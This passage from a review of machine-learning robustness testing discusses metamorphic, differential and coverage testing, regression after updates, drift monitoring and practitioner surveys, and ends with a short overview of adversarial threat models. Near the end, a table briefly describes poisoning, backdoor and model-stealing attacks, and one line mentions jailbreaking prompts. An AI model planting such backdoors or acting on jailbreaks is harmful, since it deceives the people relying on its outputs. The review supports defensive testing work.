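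| The most important class | Some errors are tolerable if the model finds nearly all the kitchens | Users may also depend on the other classes |
| The client's decision | The business has its own definition of "good enough" | The client may not know about the distribution shift |

Experts also excused individual errors. One would accept a mistake on a bathroom so unusual that it was "one out of 1,000,000", and considered an error less serious if the model had given the wrong room a probability of 60% and the right one 39%. Balayn and colleagues warn that such reasoning is questionable when the stakes are high. The user hears the same wrong answer however close the probabilities were, unless the system also reports its uncertainty.

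Another participant thought recall mattered less than precision for autonomous cars, although low recall could mean undetected pedestrians. The engineers at the Swedish workshops wanted both few misses and few false alarms.

### Relying on a developer's judgement

Some participants had worked in fields where errors can be serious, including X-ray diagnosis and airport luggage screening. Balayn and colleagues don't say how many had worked in such fields or compare their answers with the rest, so the study can't show whether these participants were more careful. A company that makes medical devices may also require checks that an individual developer would not think to mention.

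Even so, an assessor shouldn't treat a developer's statement that a model is ready as evidence about failures the developer never looked for. The assessor would learn more by asking where the test images came from, which explanations for errors the team tested, and who set the acceptance criterion. ISO/IEC's draft requires thresholds to be set before the assessment, which matters here too because a team that has already seen the results can choose a threshold the model meets.

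The answers may be hard to verify because the interviewed practitioners often documented little beyond model versions. An assessor who wants a record of rejected explanations and failed repairs should request it before development begins. For the room classifier, the assessor could also ask blind users to photograph their own homes and withhold those photos from the developers until the final test.

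A second reviewer could help find more possible faults. When three students in Johnson and colleagues' experiment saw the same group of images from one of the tools, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time. Their disagreement is a reason to test several explanations instead of accepting the first plausible one.

Participants also relied on domain experts to judge which features and errors were acceptable, but often had trouble reaching these experts. For example, someone evaluating a medical classifier may need a radiologist to judge whether a pacemaker visible in an X-ray should influence the diagnosis.

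## Which testing methods developers use

Developers who study misclassified images need correct labels for those images. Labels are expensive, and new recordings from a road or a hospital usually have none. Without labels, developers have no automatic way to check whether a network's output is right, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Researchers have proposed several ways to test a network without knowing the right answers, but evidence from developers' code suggests that few developers use these methods.

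### Testing without a known answer

A metamorphic test changes an input in a chosen way and checks whether the output responds as it should. The tester states a relation beforehand:

f(T(x)) = g(f(x))

Here f is the classifier, T is the change to the input, and g describes how the answer should change. Suppose the classifier recognises road signs. If T darkens a photograph by 20%, the sign keeps its meaning, so g leaves the answer unchanged. If T mirrors a photograph of a "turn left" sign, the arrow now points right, so g changes "turn left" to "turn right". The table shows four invented results.

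| Change | Answer before | Answer after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened by 20% | Speed limit 50 | Speed limit 50 | Pass |
| Darkened by 20% | Speed limit 50 | Speed limit 80 | Fail |
| Mirrored | Turn left | Turn right | Pass |
| Mirrored | Turn left | Turn left | Fail |

Metamorphic tests check whether a classifier gives consistent answers when a photograph is altered. If it reads different speed limits from the original and altered photographs of a sign, at least one reading is wrong, and nobody has to label the altered photograph to know that. But the test still passes if the sign says 30 and the classifier misreads it the same way both times, so metamorphic tests miss any error that the alteration doesn't change.

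The relation also has to be true. Rotating a photograph by three degrees doesn't change what a sign means, but rotating a "turn left" sign by 180 degrees makes its arrow point right. A tester who expected the same answer after that rotation would record correct answers as failures. A tester also learns little about the classifier by darkening the photograph until no person could read the sign.

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more systems that should agree and looks for disagreements. It misses mistakes that all the systems make in the same way. Suppose two sign classifiers each misread 500 of 10,000 photographs. If they misread the same 400 in the same way, and each misreads another 100 alone, the comparison flags 200 photographs and misses 400. Networks trained on similar photographs may well share many errors.

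Because code coverage reveals little about a neural network, researchers proposed criteria that count activated neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold for at least one test input. Finer criteria also track how strongly each neuron responds. In coverage-guided testing, a program generates inputs meant to activate neurons that earlier tests did not.

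An early tool, DeepXplore, combined two of these ideas by searching for inputs that make several networks disagree while activating many neurons. *Software Engineering Practice in the Development of Deep Learning Applications* (2019) describes it as the first white-box framework for testing real deep-learning systems. A white-box framework uses the network's internal values. Safety-critical uses still motivate much of this research, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) opens by mentioning autonomous driving and medical diagnostics.

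### What the test files contain

*Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, by Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues, is the largest comparison of these methods with practice. The paper is undated, but its replication package dates from 2026. The researchers examined code from public projects and surveyed 100 practitioners, so the study covers both what developers did and what they reported doing.

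For the code, they started with a collection of 3,257 machine-learning projects on GitHub. They kept the 398 that trained their own models, had at least 100 stars from users and 100 recorded changes, and had been active since May 2020. They used a scoring rule based on file names, folders and content to find 5,429 possible test files, and a language model classified 2,018 of those as tests of machine learning. A second, more capable model then assigned each of these files its main testing method from a list of 15.

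| Method | What it checks | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | The model or pipeline runs without crashing | 933 | 46.2% |
| Rule-based check | Output satisfies a fixed rule or matches a stored reference | 369 | 18.3% |
| Black-box test | Outputs are right for given inputs | 210 | 10.4% |
| Domain-specific test | Realistic cases chosen with expert knowledge | 174 | 8.6% |
| Metamorphic test | Output responds correctly to a changed input | 67 | 3.3% |
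| Fuzz test | Random inputs do not cause crashes or errors | 4 | 0.2% |
| Adversarial test | Deliberately altered inputs do not cause errors | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| Neuron coverage | Tests activate enough of the network | 0 | 0% |

The list had no category for differential testing, but rule-based checks include one form of it, comparison with a reference implementation. Some developers therefore probably use differential testing without calling it that.

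A typical smoke test from DeepChem, a chemistry library, trains a model briefly on a small dataset and checks that it scores at least 0.9 on the same data. This can reveal a broken training program, but it doesn't measure how the model would handle new molecules.

The metamorphic tests may have just as little to do with robustness. Cannavale and colleagues give an example from GluonNLP, a language-processing library, in which the test swaps the rows and columns of the input and checks that the output changes only by the same swap. This fits the definition of a metamorphic test, but it checks whether the code handles two data layouts correctly. A model could pass it and still fail whenever a sentence contains a spelling mistake. So even if the language model classified all 67 files correctly, that number is a poor estimate of how many files test robustness.

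Two of the researchers labelled 35 files by hand and agreed with the language model on 17. They considered the model's other 18 labels reasonable alternatives, since one file can use several methods. But if the sample was typical, it contained only one or two metamorphic tests, too few to show how well the model recognises them. The earlier filtering also made errors. In a sample that the researchers had checked by hand, 31% of the files the first model accepted were not machine-learning tests, and the two filtering steps together missed 29% of the real ones.

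Errors this large could easily double or halve the figure for metamorphic testing, but they are unlikely to make a method that most projects use routinely look rare.

The type of project the files came from matters more for safety-critical work. The 2,018 files came from only 146 of the 398 projects, and 47% of those 146 were general-purpose data-science and machine-learning frameworks. A framework's maintainers mainly need to know that its code works, because other people will train the final model. About five of the 146 projects (3.4%) were in medical imaging, and one (0.7%) was in autonomous driving. A car maker would normally keep its tests in a private repository, and Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge that such companies often test more rigorously.

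Even in public projects, developers may evaluate a trained model in a notebook or a separate experiment and keep only code checks in the test folder. The counts are therefore good evidence that automated test suites rarely use metamorphic tests or neuron coverage, but weaker evidence that developers never try them.

In a smaller study, Openja, Abidi and Hassan (2023) found that developers also write some tests that researchers had paid little attention to. They identified 13 types of testing in open-source projects, only seven of which had appeared in research or in an existing model of how to test machine learning.

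### What developers say they use

Cannavale and colleagues began their survey in August 2025. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and screened out anyone who had no experience with machine learning or knowledge of how to test it. They discarded 31 of the 131 completed questionnaires, mostly because respondents had failed attention checks. Of the remaining 100 people, half were developers and 30 were testers or quality engineers. Forty-seven had worked with machine-learning systems for two years or less. Thirty-seven listed autonomous systems as an area of expertise, but the researchers didn't ask whether respondents' products were safety-critical.

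Seventy-five developers said they used metamorphic testing at least about once a month, and 52 said they used it at least weekly. Eighty-four said they used smoke tests at least about once a month. The two methods look almost equally common in these answers, but smoke tests were 14 times as common in the test files.

The two sources measure different things, so the figures don't have to match. A developer who writes one metamorphic test for every 20 smoke tests can accurately report using both. The respondents also weren't the people who wrote the code, and many may work on private projects where testing is different. But some of them probably understood "metamorphic testing" loosely. The questionnaire described each method briefly, and someone who had once rotated a few images to see what happened could have counted that as metamorphic testing. Surprisingly, 94 respondents said they knew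 of metamorphic testing, the same number as for smoke testing, even though mostly researchers use the term "metamorphic testing".

Respondents were less familiar with the other methods. Thirty had never heard of neuron coverage. Ninety-one knew of adversarial testing, but only 59 reported using it. Only one file contained attack-based tests.

Few respondents knew the specialised tools. Only 33 had heard of Giskard, a testing tool for machine-learning models, and 29 had heard of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. About half of those who had heard of each tool had never used it. Giskard did not appear in the test files. Developers built their tests mainly with general-purpose libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical data, and PyTest, which runs tests of any kind.

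When the researchers asked why people rarely or never used specialised tools, respondents could choose several reasons:

| Reason | Respondents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Prefer custom checks with tools they already use | 40 |
| Poor fit with their software or workflow | 36 |
| Lack of organisational support | 34 |
| Integration takes too much effort or costs too much | 30 |
| Not aware of suitable tools | 18 |

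One respondent's team wrote its own tools "to avoid uncontrollable dependencies". This is a sensible concern for long-lived products. A car may need software updates for 15 years, but a small research project may stop maintaining its testing tool after two.

The low figures for awareness cast doubt on Cannavale and colleagues' conclusion that developers know about specialised tools and choose not to use them. Someone who has never heard of Giskard can still tick "prefer custom checks", so the 40 people who ticked that option may not have compared Giskard with their own code.

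### Retesting after an update

Teams usually test a network more than once because they retrain it on new data, change its architecture or adapt it to another camera, and each change can invalidate earlier test results. Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work.

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 22 developers from various fields about testing systems that keep changing. The reported difficulties include regression faults, collecting test data, and differences between offline and online behaviour, where a model does well on stored data but worse in the running system.

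Average accuracy can hide a regression. Suppose a road-sign classifier is right on 95% of 10,000 test photographs and its replacement is right on 96%. Errors have fallen from 500 to 400, but the new version might have corrected 250 old errors and introduced 150 new ones. If most of the new errors are on stop signs at dusk, the update has made the car more dangerous even though accuracy rose. Li, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, criticise current evaluation for focusing on overall accuracy when a "new and improved" model can make errors that the old one did not.

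Differential testing would reveal the problem by comparing the new version's output on each image with the old version's. It also works on unlabelled photographs. The team only needs to inspect the photographs on which the versions disagree, which in the example would be at least 400 instead of 10,000. Of the 250 errors that the update didn't correct, the comparison would miss those where both versions gave the same wrong answer.

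Comparing a new version of a model with the old one requires a record of what the old version did, and teams don't always have one. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for evaluating models, reports interviews with 18 practitioners, all of whom updated their models. They ran many evaluations inconsistently and in different tools, so the history of past performance was often fragmented or lost.

Some teams don't control when their model changes. One interviewee's product needed a speech service that transcribed filler words such as "um". Google's service stopped detecting them after an update, so the team had to switch to Amazon's. A team that buys a perception model from a supplier could face the same problem, with much more serious consequences, unless its contract requires notice of every update.

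Regressions in a neural network are easier to find than to prevent. A programmer can often fix a fault in conventional code by editing a few lines. Retraining a network is less selective, so correcting how it classifies stop signs may change how it classifies speed limit signs. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that companies with high reliability requirements need as few regressions as possible, but that developers find them hard to suppress because the update depends on data.

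*Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (2022), based on 87 survey responses and seven interviews with senior practitioners, reports two main problems in running tests: regressions in model performance and entanglement between components. Entanglement means that changing one component can affect another. For instance, if a new sign detector draws slightly tighter boxes around signs, the classifier that reads each box may do worse even though nobody has changed it, so the team has to retest both together.

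Some developers continue the evaluation during release. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, some of them in autonomous driving, describes evaluation that runs through several stages of deployment. A web company can give a new model to 1% of its users and withdraw it if complaints rise. Doing this with a car would expose people to the failures the team is looking for. A safer first stage is to let the new network process live images without controlling anything and compare its outputs with the approved version's.

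In offline testing, the network processes stored images, so its mistakes never affect what the car sees next. In online testing, it steers a simulated car, so a small error can move the car sideways and change every later image. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods for automated driving and found no situations in which offline tests would be as accurate as online ones at finding violations of safety requirements. A team therefore can't safely skip the online tests just because an updated network passed the offline ones.

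### Why developers rarely use the research methods

One explanation is that developers lack usable tools. The survey supports this, since poor fit, integration effort and lack of organisational support were all common answers. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) states that most research concerns individual components, and that practitioners often lack a systematic strategy for the whole life cycle and resort to ad hoc methods. A tool that tests one model in isolation may be little help to a team whose main difficulty is retesting an entire product every month.

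But a lack of tools can't explain everything, because a basic metamorphic test needs hardly any. A developer can darken a photograph, run the classifier twice and compare the answers in about ten lines of code. GluonNLP's developers wrote theirs with NumPy. Most respondents also did not say that metamorphic relations are hard to define. Only 41 agreed that they are, the fewest for any of the eight challenges in the questionnaire, though another 36 were neutral, perhaps because they had never tried to define one.

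The other explanation is that nobody has shown developers that these methods find failures that matter. The survey can't be used to test this, because its results list five reasons and none of them is that the tools don't find anything useful. A developer who believed this would probably have ticked "prefer custom checks".

This explanation is strongest for neuron coverage, as the tiny network from the discussion of formal proof shows. With its constant changed, the network's score is 0.9 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which should stay above zero for every x between −1 and 1. Two tests, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, together activate both units, and each gives a score of 0.4. Neuron coverage is 100% and both tests pass, but at x = 0.95 the score is −0.05 and the network fails. Each unit responds to a wide range of inputs, and activating it once doesn't test the whole range.

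Experiments on larger networks gave similar results. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images. Developers who ignore neuron coverage may therefore be making a good decision.

*DevMuT* (Mu, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence about deep-learning frameworks, the software used to build networks. Framework developers ignored most of the defects found by earlier research methods or considered them trivial. These defects were in the frameworks' code and not in trained classifiers, so the finding doesn't apply directly to classifiers. Mu and colleagues were also introducing a competing method, which gave them a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier ones. But the finding shows that the number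 of defects a method finds is a poor measure of its value to developers.

The second explanation is less convincing for metamorphic testing. A safety engineer would want to know if a sign classifier reads 50 in a photograph and 80 in a slightly darker copy, though how much this matters depends on whether the car compares successive images. A relation that holds for stored photographs also can't show how the whole car behaves, for the reasons Ul Haq and colleagues found. Even with these limits, a metamorphic test establishes much more than a smoke test.

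Organisational habits may explain more of the gap for metamorphic testing than tools or doubts about its value. A smoke test gives a clear pass or fail, but a metamorphic test of 1,000 photographs might produce 12 inconsistent answers, and someone then has to decide whether that is acceptable. One survey respondent described pressure from stakeholders who expected "a clear pass/fail result". A better tool would remove that pressure only if the team had already agreed on an acceptance criterion.

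## How robustness ranks against other qualities and how failures are noticed in production

A team without an agreed acceptance criterion still has to decide how much effort to put into robustness compared with accuracy, speed or privacy. In *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) (not the Wang group that surveyed image recognition) asked 15 practitioners to rate such qualities. Other surveys covered what goes wrong after release and how teams find out.

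### Ratings for nine qualities

The 15 interviewees worked for different companies in five countries, and the researchers found them through personal contacts and referrals. Their work included recommending products, summarising text, and detecting fraud, forged documents and vulnerable code. None of the job descriptions mentions a safety-critical product, though a couple are too general to classify.

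Each interviewee rated nine qualities from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important). Twelve of the 15 gave robustness a 4 or 5. Only correctness got more high ratings, from all 15. Efficiency, meaning fast answers that use few resources, got 11. Ten interviewees gave fairness a 1 or 2.

The robustness rating uses a broader definition than usual. Wang and colleagues defined robustness as reliable and harmless output on new, unseen or noisy data, and resistance to adversarial inputs. They also included security and safety concerns, reasoning that robustness failures often cause both. The abstract in the conference programme calls the combined quality "robustness & security".

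*Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, shows how much the definition matters. Its 15 interviewees have the same years of experience as those in the later version and similar jobs, so they are probably the same people. It rates robustness, security and "model relevance" (how well a model and its training data match the data it will process) separately, with 14 ratings for each quality.

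| Quality | Rated 4 or 5 in the 2024 version (of 14) | Rated 4 or 5 in the 2026 version (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 14 | 15 |
| Model relevance | 11 | Part of robustness |
| Efficiency | 10 | 11 |
| Robustness | 6 | 12 |
| Security | 3 | Part of robustness |

Robustness therefore looks twice as important in the later version. Merging the categories could alone produce most of that rise, because a person who cares about any one of the three has a reason to rate the combination highly. If each person's combined rating were the highest of their three separate ratings, at least 11 of the 14 would have given a 4 or 5.

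Merging can't explain every difference between the versions. One interviewee's rating for scalability (the ability to cope with a growing workload) fell from 4 to 1 and another's from 4 to 2, although the definition hardly changed. The 2026 paper attributes the low ratings to cloud services that now handle scaling automatically, but it doesn't mention that the same people apparently gave higher ratings before. Some interviewees may also have changed their minds about robustness.

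The 6 of 14 figure is more relevant to an engineer who worries about fog or worn sensors, because the 2024 discussion of robustness concentrated on changes in the data and treated attacks as a security matter. However, the figure comes from people who mostly work on software for banks, shops and other programmers.

### Why the ratings differed

In the 2024 version, the rating for robustness depended largely on how fast the data changed. An interviewee who looked for vulnerabilities in Python code gave it a 5, because the vulnerabilities of 2023 would differ noticeably from those of 2022. Another did similar work on Solidity, a blockchain programming language that changes more slowly, and gave it a 4. An interviewee whose model collected business information gave it a 1, because the model read a fixed set of websites in a stable format.

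The last answer resembles the argument that a model needs less robustness if its operational design domain contains only familiar inputs. That argument depends on the domain staying the same, but a website's owner can redesign the site at any time.

The 2026 version adds a legal reason, from a fraud specialist who rated robustness 5 because a generative model must withstand "jailbreaking", in which users write prompts to trick it into producing forbidden content. In the 2024 version, the interviewee with the same interviewee number rated robustness 3, which the researchers attributed to the stability of financial data. These ratings need not conflict, since the 5 concerns malicious users rather than the changes in ordinary data behind the 3.

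Wang and colleagues then surveyed 50 practitioners recruited through Prolific, who had a median of three years' experience. Respondents rated their agreement with the interview findings from 1 to 5. The statement that legal compliance makes robustness a priority averaged 4.02, the lowest of four such statements. The one about privacy averaged highest, at 4.38.

Respondents to this survey judged statements the researchers had written rather than rating the nine qualities themselves, so the survey doesn't confirm that robustness ranks second among them. People also tend to agree with plausible statements, and all eight main findings averaged at least 3.98.

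### Rare cases and how teams collect them

Interviewees described data imbalance as a major obstacle to correctness and robustness. A dataset is imbalanced when it has far fewer examples of some classes than of others. In fraud detection, fewer than 0.1% of transactions may be fraudulent, and those few may include many types of fraud.

A hypothetical fraud detector shows how a change in the mix of cases affects robustness. Suppose it catches 90% of payments with stolen cards but only 20% of payments to fake shops. If fake shops account for 5% of fraud and stolen cards for the rest, the detector catches 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20%, or 86.5%. If fake shops account for half of fraud a year later, the same detector catches only 55%.

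The team could easily miss this weakness before deployment. If 0.1% of its 100,000 recorded payments are fraudulent, it has 100 cases of fraud, about five of which involve fake shops. Its only evidence of poor performance would be that the detector caught one of those five. A car maker has the same problem if its recordings contain only a few pedestrians in snow.

The interviewees had two main remedies. The first, active learning, uses the model to choose which new examples people should label. One interviewee's team built a detector of forged documents in this way:

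1. The team trains a first model on a small labelled dataset.
2. The model processes the documents that users upload.
3. A selection rule picks out documents for review, for example those about which the model is least certain.
4. People check and label these documents.
5. The team adds them to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process.

The interviewee reported an improvement in AUC of up to 10% over labelling randomly chosen documents. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random forgery a higher suspicion score than a random genuine document. This is one person's account of the best result, so it doesn't show what other teams could expect.

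If the team uses active learning and selects documents only by the model's uncertainty, reviewers never see a forgery that the model confidently accepts as genuine. The team could also review a random sample, but if one document in 1,000 is forged, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 documents to find one forgery. Survey respondents supported active learning, with an average of 4.12, though one pointed out that it adds complexity and relies on people labelling examples promptly.

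The second remedy is to create more rare examples artificially. Two fraud specialists used SMOTE, a method that takes two similar rare examples, a and b, and creates a new one between them:

new example = a + λ(b − a), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

If a is a fraudulent payment of €200 at 2 a.m., b is one of €800 at 4 a.m. and λ is 0.5, the new example is a payment of €500 at 3 a.m. This fills gaps between known cases of fraud, but it can't produce a kind of fraud that the team has never recorded.

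For images, the forged-document specialist used rule-based augmentation, in which a program alters existing images by fixed rules. Some rules rotate, rescale or recompress a document, which is close to training for corruption robustness. Others imitate forgery by copying part of one document into another, smoothing the edges and matching the colours and lighting. Four interviewees preferred traditional methods like these to generative AI, whose output quality they considered too unstable.

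Rule-based augmentation lets the engineer control what the model learns to withstand, but it also limits the training to alterations the engineer has thought of.

### Retraining without detecting the problem

Even a well-chosen dataset becomes outdated as the world changes, a form of distribution shift that practitioners call data drift. Several interviewees had trouble detecting it. One said that waiting for performance to fall meant retraining "too late". Another's metrics sometimes missed drift and sometimes flagged drift that didn't affect the model.

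Four interviewees therefore used simple triggers for retraining. One team updated its recommendations every week, and another updated its fraud detector seasonally. A third retrained after finding 50 good examples of forged documents, and a fourth after collecting 100 new web pages.

Retraining the model is practical when new labelled data arrive regularly and each update takes few resources. It is harder for a car maker, which would have to retest its perception system after each update because retraining can introduce regressions. Survey respondents rated the finding 4.00 on average, but one warned that new data might not improve a model and could waste time and computing resources.

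Updating a model on a fixed schedule can also correct a failure without anyone learning of it. The failure may have lasted most of the week before the update, and nobody would know how many users it had affected.

### Silent failures

*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent failure as an incorrect result with no visible indication of an error. Conventional programs can fail silently too, but many faults make them stop or display an error message. A typical image classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, so one trained only to distinguish kitchens from bedrooms will label a photograph of a car park as one of the two.

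The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and referrals. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished the questionnaire, and 30 of those had relevant experience. Seventeen had worked on at least three deployed systems, but three had never deployed one. Respondents chose their five main problems with models in production from a list of 16. The table shows some of the results.

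| Problem in production | Respondents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Silent failure | 19 |
| Out-of-distribution data | 17 |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | 17 |
| Unpredictable output | 15 |
| Model uncertainty | 12 |
| Adversarial attacks | 9 |
| Input validation | 4 |

The counts for all 16 problems add up to 150, so each respondent evidently chose five. Random choices would have given each problem about nine votes. Silent failure and out-of-distribution data received well over nine, while adversarial attacks received about nine. Concern about attacks is better judged from the larger samples that other researchers have surveyed.

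The order of the top problems is less informative, because the problems overlap. Out-of-distribution data is a cause of failure, and "silent" describes how a failure appears. Someone whose classifier mislabels dark photographs without any warning could choose either or both.

The researchers also used the survey to evaluate their own protocol, ML-On-Rails. It checks for invalid inputs, out-of-distribution data and attacks, explains the model's outputs, and returns status codes like those of a web server so that other software can detect when something has gone wrong. Twenty-four of the 30 respondents agreed that its out-of-distribution detection was effective, but they were judging an illustrated example and had not used the protocol.

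This second purpose gave Abdelkader and colleagues an interest in finding that practitioners struggle with the problems their protocol addresses. They also wrote the list respondents chose from. However, respondents answered the questions about problems before the section on the protocol, which reduces the risk that the proposal influenced their answers.

The protocol would not eliminate silent failures. The baseline technique the paper describes for detecting unfamiliar data raises an alarm when the model's highest class probability is below a threshold. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%, the answer passes this check, and the software returns the code for success unless another check catches the error.

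### Learning about failures from users

When asked how they determine that a model is not working properly, 19 of the 30 respondents chose user feedback, 16 chose monitoring tools and seven chose system crashes. They could choose more than one answer. Six said they had no experience with models in production. The difference between user feedback and monitoring tools is small for a sample this size, and the answers don't show how many failures each method revealed.

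A larger survey suggests that few teams rely mainly on user feedback to monitor their systems. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, most recruited through LinkedIn and the rest through Prolific. Seventy-seven per cent said they monitored their systems. Of all respondents, 47% usually used automated monitoring, 19% manual monitoring and 9% user feedback, while 2% combined them.

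These shares add up to 77%, so each person apparently named one main technique, whereas Abdelkader and colleagues accepted several answers. The two results are therefore compatible. Many teams hear about failures from users, but far fewer rely mainly on users for monitoring.

Users can report only the errors they notice and have a reason to mention. A customer will probably complain if a fraud detector wrongly blocks their card, but when the detector misses a fraudulent payment, the thief has no reason to report it and the card's owner may not notice for weeks. User reports therefore underrepresent missed fraud relative to wrongly blocked cards.

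A lack of reported problems can be misleading. In the survey, about three-quarters of the practitioners who monitored their systems had experienced problems in operation, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring may have revealed failures that other teams missed, or teams with more problems may have been more likely to introduce monitoring. The survey data can't separate these explanations.

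### What monitoring tools do

The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025) gives more detail about the tools. It has 135 responses, but as few as 64 people answered some questions. Monitoring was the most common challenge, chosen by 42%, while 14% chose security. The published results include no question about robustness itself, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

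In-house systems made up 41% of the answers about monitoring tools, and Evidently, a tool for evaluating and monitoring models, made up 27%. The published answers don't include "none", so these figures aren't shares of all teams. In a newsletter sent while the survey was still open, the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety reported that about 40% of organisations didn't monitor their machine learning. If that share held until the survey closed, about a quarter of all organisations surveyed used an in-house system.

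That 40% is also higher than the 23% of Naveed and colleagues' respondents who did not monitor. Both samples were self-selected, and the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety cautions that its findings describe its respondents, not practitioners in general.

Many monitoring tools compare groups of inputs rather than assess whether to trust a single output. For example, Naveed and colleagues list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among the methods practitioners use to detect drift. For a quantity such as image brightness, the test compares the share of images at or below each level in two datasets and finds the largest difference. If that difference occurs at a level where the share is 20% for the training images and 35% for this week's images, the test statistic is 0.15.

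With 1,000 images in each group, a gap above about 0.06 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so the tool would report drift. With 50 in each group, the threshold is about 0.27 and the tool would report nothing. The test therefore needs a sizeable batch of images to detect a moderate change. Even then, it can't establish whether the darker images cause the model to make more mistakes, which was the interviewee's complaint about irrelevant drift.

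Tools can also produce too many alerts. If a tool checks 200 properties of the data every day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team will receive two false alarms a day on average. Naveed's respondents described alert fatigue, in which repeated false alarms add to the workload and people may start to ignore them. Raising the thresholds would reduce alerts but could hide a real problem.

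### A shopping application and a braking system

Few of the people in these surveys build products for which a late warning could kill someone. Abdelkader and colleagues didn't ask whether a product was safety-critical. Thirteen of their respondents worked on health and fitness applications, which could include both step counters and medical software, and four worked on travel and navigation. In Naveed and colleagues' sample, 12% had experience in healthcare. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety lists 4% of its respondents in healthcare, 4% in aerospace and defence, and 1% in the car industry, which is probably one or two people. People in these industries don't necessarily work on safety-critical models.

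Waiting for feedback is often reasonable in a shopping application. Suppose an update makes a shop recommend winter coats in July. Customers ignore the coats or complain, sales fall, and the company restores the previous model, with no lasting harm to anyone. Three of Wang and colleagues' interviewees also limited the risk by first releasing new models to fewer than 5% of users.

Detecting and fixing a problem can also take days. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents needed one or two days, and about 40% needed between three days and more than a week. That delay may be acceptable in less urgent applications, but a car may have less than a second to start braking.

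The delay is longer when failures are rare. Suppose an automatic braking system fails to brake for a pedestrian once per million kilometres. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 40 kilometres a day, would have one such failure every two and a half days. If the manufacturer recognises a pattern after three reports and then needs two days to correct it, the fleet will have had almost four potentially fatal failures on average in the nine and a half days before the correction.

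A braking system therefore needs evidence of robustness before release, a way to detect problems while the car is moving, and a safe response to them. Detection could use a runtime monitor that fits the limited memory and processing time of the car's computers. When Abdelkader and colleagues asked what should happen if a model deviates from normal behaviour, 21 respondents chose retraining, 17 chose alerts, and only one suggested undoing the latest change. The listed answers didn't include switching to a simpler backup system, as the safety cage would.

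Driver reports are useful after release, particularly about needless braking, which drivers notice immediately. Drivers are less likely to notice when the system misses a pedestrian, because if they see the pedestrian and brake in time, they may never learn that the system failed to react. A manufacturer that relied on complaints could conclude that false alarms were its main problem and make the system less sensitive, which would make it miss more pedestrians.

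## Surveys and interviews on adversarial attacks

Practitioners in the surveys above mostly described accidental production failures. An attacker can choose the input on which a model does worst. Attacks ranked well behind silent failures in Abdelkader and colleagues' survey. Five earlier studies, all with fieldwork completed by July 2023, asked practitioners about attacks in more detail.

### Threat models

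A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can do and wants. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker doesn't but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. The surveys cover several kinds of attack, but only evasion exploits a lack of adversarial robustness.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to a finished model | A wrong output |
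| Poisoning | Alters the training data | A less accurate model |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden pattern during training | A chosen output whenever the pattern appears |
| Model stealing | Submits inputs and records the outputs | A copy of the model |
| Membership inference | Examines outputs for signs of the training data | Learning whether a particular record was in that data |

Threat models for the same system can differ greatly. A vandal who wants cars to misread a road sign probably doesn't know the classifier's weights and can't edit the camera's image, but can cover half the sign. In a typical white-box test, the simulated attacker knows every weight and can change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount. A classifier that passes this test may still misread a half-covered sign.

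### The first interviews

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers, who worked for Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of each organisation's models and the person responsible for its security. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. Twenty-two of the organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government, where one might expect people to take attacks seriously.

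Even so, only five of the 28 said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Kumar and colleagues also report this figure as 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily.

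Kumar and colleagues asked each of 28 organisations which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, but only two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as an altered road sign. The researchers suggest this may be because the organisations had no physical products like cars or drones. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about car makers. The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.

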